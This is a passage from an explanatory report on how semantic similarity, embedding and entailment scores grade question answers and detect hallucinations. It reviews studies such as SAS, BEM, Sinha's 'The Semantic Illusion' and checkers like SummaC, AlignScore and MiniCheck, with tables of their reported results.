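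An experiment by Reimers and Gurevych supports this explanation. They used 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which people had rated for similarity. When the training data covered all three topics, the larger cross-encoder and bi-encoder both reached a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings. When the researchers trained the models on two topics and tested them on the third, the correlation fell to 0.60 for the cross-encoder and 0.53 for the bi-encoder. They suggest that the cross-encoder could still compare the arguments word by word, whereas the bi-encoder had to assign each argument on an unfamiliar topic a suitable vector before comparing it with another.

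Because a cross-encoder processes both texts together, its score can depend on which text comes first. Swapping the texts changes the position of every token, and the design doesn't guarantee that the two scores will agree. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, found that SAS scored the pair "11" and "eleven" at 0.09, but "eleven" and "11" at 0.89. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Swapping the texts in BERTScore exchanges precision and recall but leaves the unweighted F1 unchanged.

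The score should sometimes depend on the order of the two texts, as with the long and short answers about Warsaw's flora, but "11" and "eleven" mean the same in either order. Averaging the scores from both orders would remove this dependence but take twice the computation. For "11" and "eleven", the average would be 0.49, which is still far too low.

### What the training teaches

Much of the training for these scores uses people's ratings of sentence pairs. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known collection, the STS Benchmark (for *semantic textual similarity*), which contains 8,628 pairs of English sentences from news, image captions and online forums. The ratings run from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning), with 3 for sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information.

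Reimers and Gurevych trained a bi-encoder on these pairs by computing the cosine for each pair and adjusting the model to reduce the squared difference between the cosine and the human rating. A cross-encoder can learn to output the rating directly, and for SAS, Risch and colleagues used one trained on the STS Benchmark. Their bi-encoder was trained first on *paraphrase pairs*, which are different wordings of the same content, and then on the STS ratings.

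A model can learn these ratings perfectly and still score factual answers badly. One pair from the 2017 competition describes a girl in water, with goggles and a swimming cap in one sentence and without them in the other. Human raters gave the pair 3.0 out of 5, which is reasonable for similarity because the girl and the water appear in both. But the sentences contradict each other as answers to a question about what she wore. A model that matched the raters perfectly would score the pair 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would pass a cut-off of 0.5.

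*Contrastive learning* uses comparisons instead of ratings. The training moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of non-matching texts apart. In one version, Reimers and Gurevych took an anchor sentence with vector a, a matching sentence p and a non-matching sentence n, and minimised:

loss = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

The double bars stand for distance. The loss is zero once the matching sentence is closer to the anchor than the non-matching one by at least 1. The definition of a match therefore affects what the model learns. In this experiment, sentences matched if they came from the same section of a Wikipedia article. In one example, from an article about the broadcaster Alice Arnold, a sentence about joining a BBC drama company in 1988 matches one about media attention in 2012, while the non-matching sentence is about her playing golf. Such examples teach a model to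 group sentences by topic, even when they report different events in different years.

Training on harder non-matching examples can teach a model finer distinctions. In *Q-NL Verifier*, Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues (2025) trained models to check whether an English question matched a formal database query. For non-matching examples, they had a language model write questions that closely resembled the right one but meant something else, because the models could have rejected the translation of a different query just by noticing different names. A similar set of answers with altered dates could train a scorer to penalise WRONG YEAR.

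Even such a scorer would detect only disagreement with the reference. If the reference wrongly gives 1876, the candidate with 1876 will score highest. A rater can score the similarity of the goggles sentences without knowing whether the girl existed, and the labels on paraphrases and Wikipedia sections don't record whether the texts are true either. A model trained on such data to predict how closely two texts are related is not trained to tell which of them is true.

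SAS also compares the two answers without the question, so it cannot detect when a missing word matters, as with "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus note that BEM, the classifier trained on human verdicts about SQuAD answers, performed better with the question included.

The training target also affects how the scores are spread. Schwabe and colleagues trained their cross-encoder to separate matches from non-matches, and its scores clustered near 0 and 1. Their bi-encoder's cosines were more spread out, so moving the cut-off had more effect on which pairs counted as matches. Scores from different designs are also on different scales, so a cut-off chosen for one can't be used for another. For the correct answer "the NFL" against the reference "National Football League", Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report 0.90 from SAS, 0.50 from a bi-encoder and 0.43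 from BERTScore.

### Counting model passes

People often describe cross-encoders as slow, but that depends on how many pairs they have to compare. In a search for the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder must process every possible pair:

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 passes

Reimers and Gurevych estimated that this would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder needed 10,000 passes, which took about 5 seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines.

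Scoring answers requires far fewer comparisons, because each candidate is compared only with the reference for its own question. Suppose M systems answer N questions, each with one reference. A bi-encoder can process each reference once, store the vector and reuse it for every system, for a total of N + NM passes. A cross-encoder can't reuse its results, because each depends on both texts, but it needs only one pass per pair, for a total of NM. With K references per question, the totals become N(K + M) for the bi-encoder and NMK for the cross-encoder.

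| Design | Passes for 1,000 questions, 20 systems, 1 reference | The same with 5 references |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder, vectors stored | 21,000 | 25,000 |
| Bi-encoder, both texts processed again for every pair | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Cross-encoder | 20,000 | 100,000 |

With one reference per question, the cross-encoder makes slightly fewer passes than the bi-encoder. Each pass is longer, however, because the input contains both texts, and the number of attention weights grows with the square of the input length. Two texts of n tokens each need 2n² weights when processed separately and 4n² when processed together. Storing vectors saves the most computation when there are several references per question or when researchers keep adding new systems to an old test.

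BERTScore can reuse stored references in the same way, but it has to keep a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. It also computes a cosine for every pair of reference and candidate tokens, though these cosines take little computation compared with the model passes. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translations with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

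Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus timed all the designs on one computer without using a graphics processor. For their largest set, of about 3,600 answer pairs, overlap scores took about 10 seconds, the bi-encoder 2 minutes, BERTScore 3 minutes and the cross-encoder 10 minutes. But the cross-encoder was a bigger model, with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token, against 12 layers and 768 numbers for the bi-encoder. Its size alone means it needs about 3.6 times as much computation per token. Because the answers were short, model size probably explains more of the fivefold difference than joint processing does.

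### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

Bi-encoders and cross-encoders are still in use, but with newer models. In 2025, Schwabe and colleagues built both on ModernBERT, which is more efficient than BERT and does better on standard tests. They also had GPT-4o write the matching and non-matching training examples instead of collecting human ratings. This makes it much cheaper to train a scorer for a particular kind of error, but mistakes in the generated examples can carry over into the scorer.

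Older models also remain in use. *NoRA* (2026), a test of how AI models reason about appropriate actions in first-person scenes, needed to match short phrases. Using a language model to judge every pair would have been expensive and hard to reproduce, so the researchers tried two bi-encoders and two cross-encoders instead. A cross-encoder based on RoBERTa and trained on the STS Benchmark agreed best with GPT-5.4's scores on individual cases. The other cross-encoder, trained to rank search results, agreed less well, so processing both phrases together was not enough by itself. Because GPT-5.4's scores were the reference, any errors it shared with the best-performing cross-encoder would have counted in that model's favour.

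## How well do semantic similarity scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

Semantic similarity scores are most useful if they can recognise correct answers that share no words with the reference, because overlap scores give those answers no credit. In 2021, Risch and colleagues tested their cross-encoder score, SAS, on such cases by separating answer pairs with a token F1 of zero from the rest. They used 942 pairs from SQuAD and 3,658 from NQ-open. The table shows Pearson's correlation between each score and human labels.

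| Score | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore, plain BERT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, model trained on similarity | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
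| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

BLEU and token F1 give zero to every pair without shared words, so they can't tell these pairs apart. SAS came close to human performance on the SQuAD pairs without shared words, where two annotators' labels correlated at only 0.61. On NQ-open, every trained score did much worse, and plain BERTScore was no better than ROUGE-L.

### Similar answers and correct answers

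The labels on the two question sets measure different things. In each SQuAD pair, the two texts were reference answers from different people to the same question. Annotators labelled a pair 0 if the answers were completely dissimilar, 1 if one was a less detailed version of the other, and 2 if they had the same meaning. Both answers in every pair count as correct in the test set, so it contains hardly any wrong ones. A high correlation on SQuAD therefore shows that a score can be used to identify rewording, but not to detect errors.

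For NQ-open, people labelled each pair of a reference answer and a system's answer as definitely incorrect, possibly correct or definitely correct. Risch and colleagues treated these as three levels of similarity, but Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, who re-analysed the data in 2022, point out that the labels record whether the system's answer is true. One question asks for a city in the Midwest of the United States. The reference is Des Moines and the system's answer is Kansas City, which is also correct. A perfect measure of similarity would disagree with the labels by scoring this pair low, and by scoring a sentence with one wrong digit high.

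Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes in the data. For the question of what to call a person who cannot speak, the reference answer was "sign language" and the system's was "mute". But when Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus corrected about 70 such cases, the correlations for SAS improved by only about one percentage point.

### The 2022 re-analysis of SAS

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also replaced Pearson's coefficient with rank correlations. These are their results for Spearman's coefficient:

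| Score | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore, model trained on similarity | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| SAS | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

On NQ-open, SAS is barely ahead of ROUGE-L for answer pairs that share no words, the cases where overlap scores most need replacing. It keeps a clear lead when the answers share some words. It also stayed ahead on a smaller set of German pairs without shared words, at 0.43 against 0.35 for the similarity-trained BERTScore.

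The two coefficients probably disagree because most SAS scores are close to zero. Pearson's coefficient gives a lot of weight to the few high scores, so it rises if those belong to correct answers. A rank correlation also depends on the order of the low scores, which may be close to random. If this explanation is right, a high SAS score is good evidence that two answers match, but a low one is weak evidence of whether the candidate is correct.

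Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus examined correct answers with very low scores to find out what SAS misses. Names were the largest group, including aliases such as "Walter Padick" for "Randall Flagg", a character in *The Dark Tower*. They then trained a bi-encoder on about 40,000 pairs of names and also used it for BERTScore. On NQ-open pairs without shared words, this raised BERTScore's rank correlation only from 0.23 to 0.26.

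SAS also handled numbers poorly. Its score for the pair "11" and "eleven" changed greatly depending on their order, and it often disagreed with the human labels on amounts, dates and years. But numbers don't explain its low correlations overall. When the researchers removed every NQ-open question with a number in the reference answer, Kendall's τ for SAS fell from 0.41 to 0.35 on pairs with shared words, and from 0.11 to 0.10 on the others.

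### BEM and training on correctness

SAS was trained on ratings of how similar two sentences are. Bulian and colleagues trained the classifier BEM in 2022 on 9,090 judgements of whether one answer could replace another. Like SAS, BEM is a cross-encoder, but it is smaller and takes the question as input along with the two answers. The table shows how often each method agreed with human raters on SQuAD answers that had failed exact match.

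| Method | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 54.7% |
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.5 | 70.3% |
| BERTScore, fitted cut-off | 70.9% |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, fitted cut-off | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

BERTScore did worse than token F1, so contextual embeddings alone did not improve on counting shared words. Most of BEM's advantage seems to come from its training labels. On answers from one system, a version given only the reference and candidate answers agreed with raters 89.3% of the time. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, but adding the Wikipedia passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. Bulian and colleagues suggest that too few training examples depended on the passage for the model to learn to use it.

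BEM also gave good estimates of whole systems' accuracy. Human raters judged BiDAF, XLNet and Luke to be 83.3%, 96.7% and 96.8% accurate. BEM's estimates were 84.6%, 96.0% and 97.0%, while token F1 gave 80.8%, 94.2% and 95.0%. On 300 NQ-open answers that had failed exact match, BEM's verdicts matched the researchers' assessment 87% of the time.

Training on correctness labels helps a scorer detect the kinds of error in its training data. BEM was trained only on copied answers, which may be why it accepted some of InstructGPT's unsupported details in the tests by Kamalloo and colleagues.

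### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies confirm that processing two texts together does not guarantee a better score. *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires* (Kainz, Labek and Viviani, 2026) compares cross-encoders and bi-encoders built on the same three base models. Each model was used to predict, from the wording of the items alone, how strongly people's responses to different personality scales correlate. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each model's similarity scores explained.

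| Base model | German, cross-encoder | German, bi-encoder | English, cross-encoder | English, bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The cross-encoder was clearly better in two of the six comparisons. The MiniLM cross-encoder, which did worst, had been trained to rank search results. Kainz and colleagues conclude that a model's training matters more than its architecture. Their texts were questionnaire items, so the study can't show which design is better at grading answers. The two bi-encoders and two cross-encoders in *NoRA* all ranked the tested AI systems in the same order.

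Yotkova and colleagues ran a more direct test. They scored 7,827 answers from their eight classes of correctness and counted how often each metric gave the more correct of two answers the higher score (50% by chance). Their own metric, CAP, combines the question with each answer to form a statement, then uses a cross-encoder to estimate whether each statement entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. COMET is a model trained on human ratings of translations.

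| Metric | All pairs of classes | Correct answer with a true addition over one with a false addition | Correct answer that differs from the reference over a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 55% | 28% | 36% |
| BERTScore | 56% | 31% | 57% |
| COMET | 61% | 42% | 61% |
| CAP | 78% | 69% | 73% |

BERTScore did little better than ROUGE-L overall, and it usually preferred the answer with the false addition. CAP had some advantage because its developers chose its settings on another 1,000 answers from the same benchmark. Even so, it preferred an incomplete answer to a complete one with true extra detail 84% of the time. Most of the labels came from a language model, but they agreed well with human labels on the 1,638 examples that people checked (kappa = 0.78).

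A small Portuguese study found an even weaker link between BERTScore and correctness. Da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, had four language models answer 50 questions and asked native speakers to rate the answers. BERTScore's correlation with the correctness ratings was 0.03. However, there was little variation for any metric to detect, because the ratings averaged about 4.6 out of 5 and the raters often disagreed.

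One answer in the study, which wrongly stated that the text did not give an oil well's location, had a BERTScore of about 0.59. Da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira treat this as a high score for a wrong answer. But each model's average BERTScore was between 0.78 and 0.81, so the wrong answer scored well below a typical answer.

### Why a false answer can score high

A wrong date, name, unit or negation usually changes only one or two words and leaves the topic and the rest of the sentence in place. The effect is easy to calculate for BERTScore. Suppose a candidate copies a reference of n tokens but replaces one of them, and the old and new tokens have a cosine of s. If the other tokens' embeddings stay about the same, precision, recall and F1 are all equal to:

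(n − 1 + s) / n = 1 − (1 − s) / n

Now suppose a correct paraphrase uses different words throughout, and its tokens match the reference with an average cosine of p. Its score is p, so the false copy scores higher whenever:

(1 − s) / n < 1 − p

With ten tokens and s = 0.5, the false copy scores 0.95, which is higher than a good paraphrase with p = 0.90. In a text of 100 tokens, the same error would lower the score by only 0.005. In a one-word answer, the score would fall to s, or 0.5. Real embeddings also change with context, but usually not enough to offset a long stretch of matching text.

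Bi-encoders have a similar problem when they average token vectors, and the training data can make it worse. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of textual similarity depends mainly on topic and omits information such as negation.

### Measured scores for changed facts

Several recent studies have measured how changes in meaning affect semantic similarity scores. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a language model to write two versions of each of 8,327 texts. One was a near-copy with a single error, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and the other was a longer rewrite meant to keep every fact. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two edits to a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. One changes "may be available" to "may very well be available", and the other negates the sentence. Frias (2026), in *Similarity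 Gates Approve Reversals*, tested instructions with altered meanings, including one for patients with chest tightness in which "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug".

| Change | Cosine for the altered text | Cosine for a harmless rewording | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong fact, average of 8,327 texts | 0.992 | 0.827 | F2LLM-v2-80M |
| Negation in one long sentence | 0.98 | 0.96 | SONAR |
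| "Withhold" changed to "administer" | 0.961 | 0.869 to 0.993, for 15 other instructions | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 |

In Adeola's test, the version with the error scored higher than the faithful rewrite 99.58% of the time. Part of the gap in scores comes from length, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. The gap was 0.22 for the quarter of rewrites that lengthened the original most and 0.12 for the quarter that lengthened it least. Most rewrites in that last quarter were still far longer than the originals, so the test doesn't show how large the gap would be at equal length. Nobody checked by hand whether the rewrites had kept every fact.

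Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial texts and found that they generally struggled with numerical details, such as the difference between a company's market share growing by 2% and by 20%.

Frias compared several kinds of change in a test of a *drift guard*, a program that should raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same thing. It used a cosine of 0.60 as its cut-off. All 56 instructions with altered meanings scored at least 0.83, so the guard approved every one. No other cut-off would have worked well either, as the cosine's AUROC for separating altered instructions from faithful rewrites shows:

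| Change | First set of instructions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| A condition deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

On these instructions, cosine similarity was close to chance at distinguishing negated versions from faithful rewrites. It was far below chance when a quantity or unit had been changed, because the altered instruction usually scored as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite did.

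### Separating wording from meaning

Frias shows that the usual way of testing embeddings exaggerates how poorly they capture negation and changed facts. People tend to reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one or two words, but they often restate it by replacing most of them. In Frias's material, a natural reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%. When the test compared these two groups, the AUROC was exactly zero in 13 of 18 cases (nine embedding model versions on two tasks).

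Frias then rewrote each of 20 statements in four ways, keeping or reversing the meaning in wording either close to the original or distant from it. With word overlap held constant, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. When reversals and paraphrases both shared about 72% of their words with the original, the two best models reached between 0.79 and 0.90. These models do respond to a reversed meaning, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh that response. The numbers are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind. The 95% confidence interval for the best result, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

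A fixed cut-off still isn't safe, because the best cut-off for close wordings typically differed by 0.26 from the best one for distant wordings. Frias tried to correct for this by combining the cosine with a count of shared words. On one set of instructions, the combined rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and altered texts) of 75%. On a second set, written separately, it fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

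The same study tested the default answer grader in LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications with language models. The grader accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the embedding model, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the texts with the wrong meaning, and it accepted the correct ones only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. The texts were short statements and instructions, many deliberately close to the original, so these error rates may not apply to ordinary answers. However, the default cut-off does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones that closely resemble the reference.

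### Training a model to notice changed facts

Similarity training may cause part of the problem, but different training only partly fixed it in one test. Adeola trained the F2LLM model further on 66,610 sets of three texts, to place a faithful rewrite closer to the original than an altered copy. The average cosine rose to 0.982 for the rewrites and fell to 0.950 for the altered copies, yet the rewrite scored higher in only 29% of cases, up from 0.4%. The averages moved apart because the model scored some altered copies much lower, while most still scored slightly higher than the rewrites. For these figures to hold, the rewrite must have led by at least 0.11 on average in the cases the model got right.

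The training also made the model give lower scores when information was missing. Its score for one accurate summary of a football article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, although human experts had given the summary full marks for consistency. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02. A scorer like this would probably give SHORT, the correct answer about Marie Curie, a lower score for leaving out her name.

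The model also still made mistakes about who did what. The score for a summary that combined real names from an article on Liverpool football club with false claims about a player rose from 0.41 to 0.89. The training examples contrasted complete rewrites with texts that contained small errors, and the model learned that contrast only partly. Adeola describes the model as a tool for studying whether texts keep their facts, and warns against using it as a general measure of factuality.

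### "The Semantic Illusion"

Tests with altered copies show what can go wrong, but their errors are artificial. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) compared artificial errors with ones that language models had produced. Sinha studied answers based on retrieved documents and counted an answer as a hallucination if the documents didn't support it, so each answer was compared with a source text instead of a short reference answer.

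Sinha's detector averages three scores, each of which is higher for a more suspicious answer:

- 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any retrieved document
- 1 minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's content words with no similar word in the documents

To set the cut-off, Sinha used *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a statistical guarantee without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. It starts with n known hallucinations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position k as the cut-off, where:

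k = (n + 1) × α, rounded up

The detector flags any answer that scores at or above the cut-off. If a new hallucination comes from the same source as the first n, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. The chance that the detector misses it is therefore k / (n + 1), or about α. With 595 known hallucinations and α = 0.05, k is 30 and the chance is 30/596, or 5.03%. A strict 5% limit would require rounding down to 29, but the difference is negligible here.

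The guarantee covers only the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. It sets no limit on the *false positive rate*, the share of faithful answers that the detector flags by mistake. A program that flags everything would catch every hallucination and have a false positive rate of 100%. Sinha's results at a target of 95% were:

| Data | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | False positive rate |
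|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector met its target on Natural Questions without flagging any faithful answers. The hallucinations there were answers swapped in from other questions, so they had little in common with the documents. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for hallucinations and 0.30 for faithful answers. Catching 95% of the HaluEval hallucinations required lowering the cut-off from 0.47 to 0.06, about two standard deviations below the average score for faithful answers.

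A false positive rate of 100% is best judged against guessing. A program that flags 95% of answers at random catches 95% of hallucinations and has a false positive rate of 95%. Compared with guessing, the detector did slightly worse on HaluEval, slightly better on RAGTruth and much better on WikiBio, although its false positive rate on WikiBio was still too high for most uses.

Lowering the target did not help on HaluEval. With a target of 80%, the detector caught 80.6% of hallucinations and flagged 90.2% of faithful answers. Sinha also tried other methods there:

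| Method | Hallucinations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| BGE reranker, a cross-encoder trained for search | 94.9% | 99% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The abstract describes the judge as GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o-mini. It missed a third of the hallucinations, so its 7% isn't directly comparable with the other rates. Sinha estimates that if the embedding method also missed a third, it would still flag about 78% of faithful answers. The judge therefore does better, but by less than the contrast between 7% and 100% suggests.

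### How far the result reaches

The conformal guarantee can't establish Sinha's conclusion that the failure is a fundamental property of semantic similarity. It describes how often one score with one cut-off catches hallucinations, and it doesn't apply to models that Sinha did not test. None of the similarity models in the study was trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers, as BEM was. The two entailment models did much better than guessing, which counts against the claim that every method other than a language model judge fails.

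Some of the evidence also comes from small samples of faithful text. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 faithful answers, and its 95% confidence interval of 77.2% to 94.5% barely excludes guessing. WikiBio had only about 19 faithful texts, because 92% of its 238 texts contained hallucinations.

Sinha suggests that training on human feedback makes a model's errors more plausible and so harder to detect. GPT-3, which had no such training, produced the model-written errors that were easiest to detect. But the WikiBio test also used longer texts, a different task and different labels, and any of these could explain the result. Testing Sinha's explanation would require answers to the same questions from a model before and after such training.

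The contrast between 0% and 100% is still relevant to scoring against a reference, because swapped answers are easy to detect there too. When a question asked for a murderer's name and the reference was "Amma", SAS gave the wrong answer "Luke" a score of 0.01. A test made up of such answers would make a similarity score look reliable, even if the score accepted most answers with a wrong year. Adeola's results show that this weakness with near misses also affects a 2026 embedding model, though one with only 80 million parameters. None of these studies tested the largest current embedding models on both short answers with one wrong fact and correct paraphrases of the same length.

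## How is an answer checked against a source text?

Similarity scores estimate how close two texts are, but an answer can closely match its source and still be false. *Entailment* is a stricter relation. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Recognising this relation is called *natural language inference* (NLI). A model takes a *premise*, here the source text, and a *hypothesis*, here the answer, and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and *neutral*. Neutral means that the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

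Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867" entails "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one because it leaves out the date. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't show which text contains more.

With the reference as the source, the Curie candidates get these labels:

| Candidate | Does the reference entail it? | Does it entail the reference? |
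|---|---|---|
| SHORT, written as a sentence | Yes | Yes |
| WRONG YEAR | No, contradiction | No, contradiction |
| NEGATED | No, contradiction | No, contradiction |
| ADDED CLAIM | No, neutral | Yes |

WRONG YEAR contradicts the reference because a person has only one birth year. ADDED CLAIM is neutral because the reference doesn't mention prizes. If the candidate had correctly said she won two Nobel Prizes instead of three, the label would still be neutral. Telling the true addition from the false one requires a source that covers the prizes, such as a full biography.

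Most checkers need only a yes-or-no verdict, so they merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "unsupported". *TRUE* does this for all its test data.

### Turning a short answer into a sentence

An answer such as "Warsaw, 7 November 1867" is neither true nor false without its question. A program therefore has to combine the two into a statement, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867", before it can test whether the source text entails the statement.

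Rewriting a question and its answer as a statement can introduce errors. The training data for AlignScore, a checker from 2023, included questions and answers that a language model had rewritten this way. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found that many of these statements were badly written and made the checker worse. They got better results by joining the question and the answer without rewriting them.

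A sentence taken from a longer answer can be unclear on its own. "She was born there in 1867" depends on an earlier sentence for the person and the place. Tang and colleagues (*MiniCheck*, 2024) had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences so that they made sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but did not improve the accuracy of any checker they tested. They suggest that a checker can often guess from the source text what a pronoun refers to. Rewriting may still matter when a program has to search for the source, since "she was born there" is a poor search query.

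### SummaC: comparing sentence with sentence

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to the length of the texts. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while a checker has to compare a summary with a whole article. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's third sentence.

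SummaC therefore splits both texts and runs the model on every pair of sentences. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
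| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column and averages them:

score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

The 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence, but averaging partly hides it. A ten-sentence answer with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would score 0.89. Taking the lowest value instead would fix this, but *TRUE* warns that it would also wrongly reject more answers, since a single mistake by the NLI model would be enough.

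A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses every score in the column. On six sets of labelled summaries, where guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, this version scored 74.4%, the version that uses the maximum scored 72.1%, and an NLI model that read whole texts scored 61.3%.

Splitting both texts helped less when the NLI model had better training. Laban and colleagues found that splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% for a model trained on ordinary sentence pairs. A model trained on VitaminC, a collection based on factual revisions to Wikipedia in which the evidence before and after an edit supports different claims, scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

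### AlignScore: one model for many kinds of data

AlignScore also takes the best match for each sentence of the answer and averages the scores, but it compares each sentence with source passages of about 350 tokens instead of single sentences. Its model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. Each example has a context, a claim and a label for how well they agree.

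More data did not always help. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi cleaned the training set, used about a tenth of it with a newer base model, and added examples with altered names and numbers. Their version had an average AUROC of 0.831 over four collections of tests, against 0.796 for the original. They also found that small changes in spelling could mislead AlignScore:

| Change to a supported claim | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Their version after |
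|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" (harmless) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The second row is a false rejection caused by a comma, which the normalisation for exact match would have removed.

Some of the training labels also reflect similarity instead of entailment. In the revised version, a sentence pair counts as faithful if its human similarity rating is at least 45% of the maximum. The sentences about the girl with and without goggles were rated 3 out of 5, so such a pair would teach the model to accept a contradiction.

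### MiniCheck: training on synthetic errors

Tang and colleagues wanted a small model that could check every fact in a sentence and combine evidence from several sentences in the source. Few existing training examples required this, so they had GPT-4 create some. In one method, they split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim.

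One claim in the data gives the capacity of Tijuana Stadium as 3,000. The supporting document puts the original capacity at 1,500 and mentions a renovation that doubled it. The other document leaves out the renovation. A model that relies only on shared words and topics would score the two documents almost equally, so to label them correctly it has to learn to infer the new capacity from the original figure and the renovation.

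A second method used real news articles. GPT-4 summarised part of an article in one sentence. The researchers then deleted the article's sentences one at a time and had GPT-4 check which facts the remaining text still supported.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which the researchers added 21,000 from an existing NLI collection. Training on the NLI examples alone gave a balanced accuracy of 59.9% on their benchmark. Adding the synthetic ones raised it to 74.7%, even though many synthetic labels were wrong. When three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand, about 79% of the labels matched their agreed verdicts.

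### QAGS and QAFactEval: comparing answers to questions

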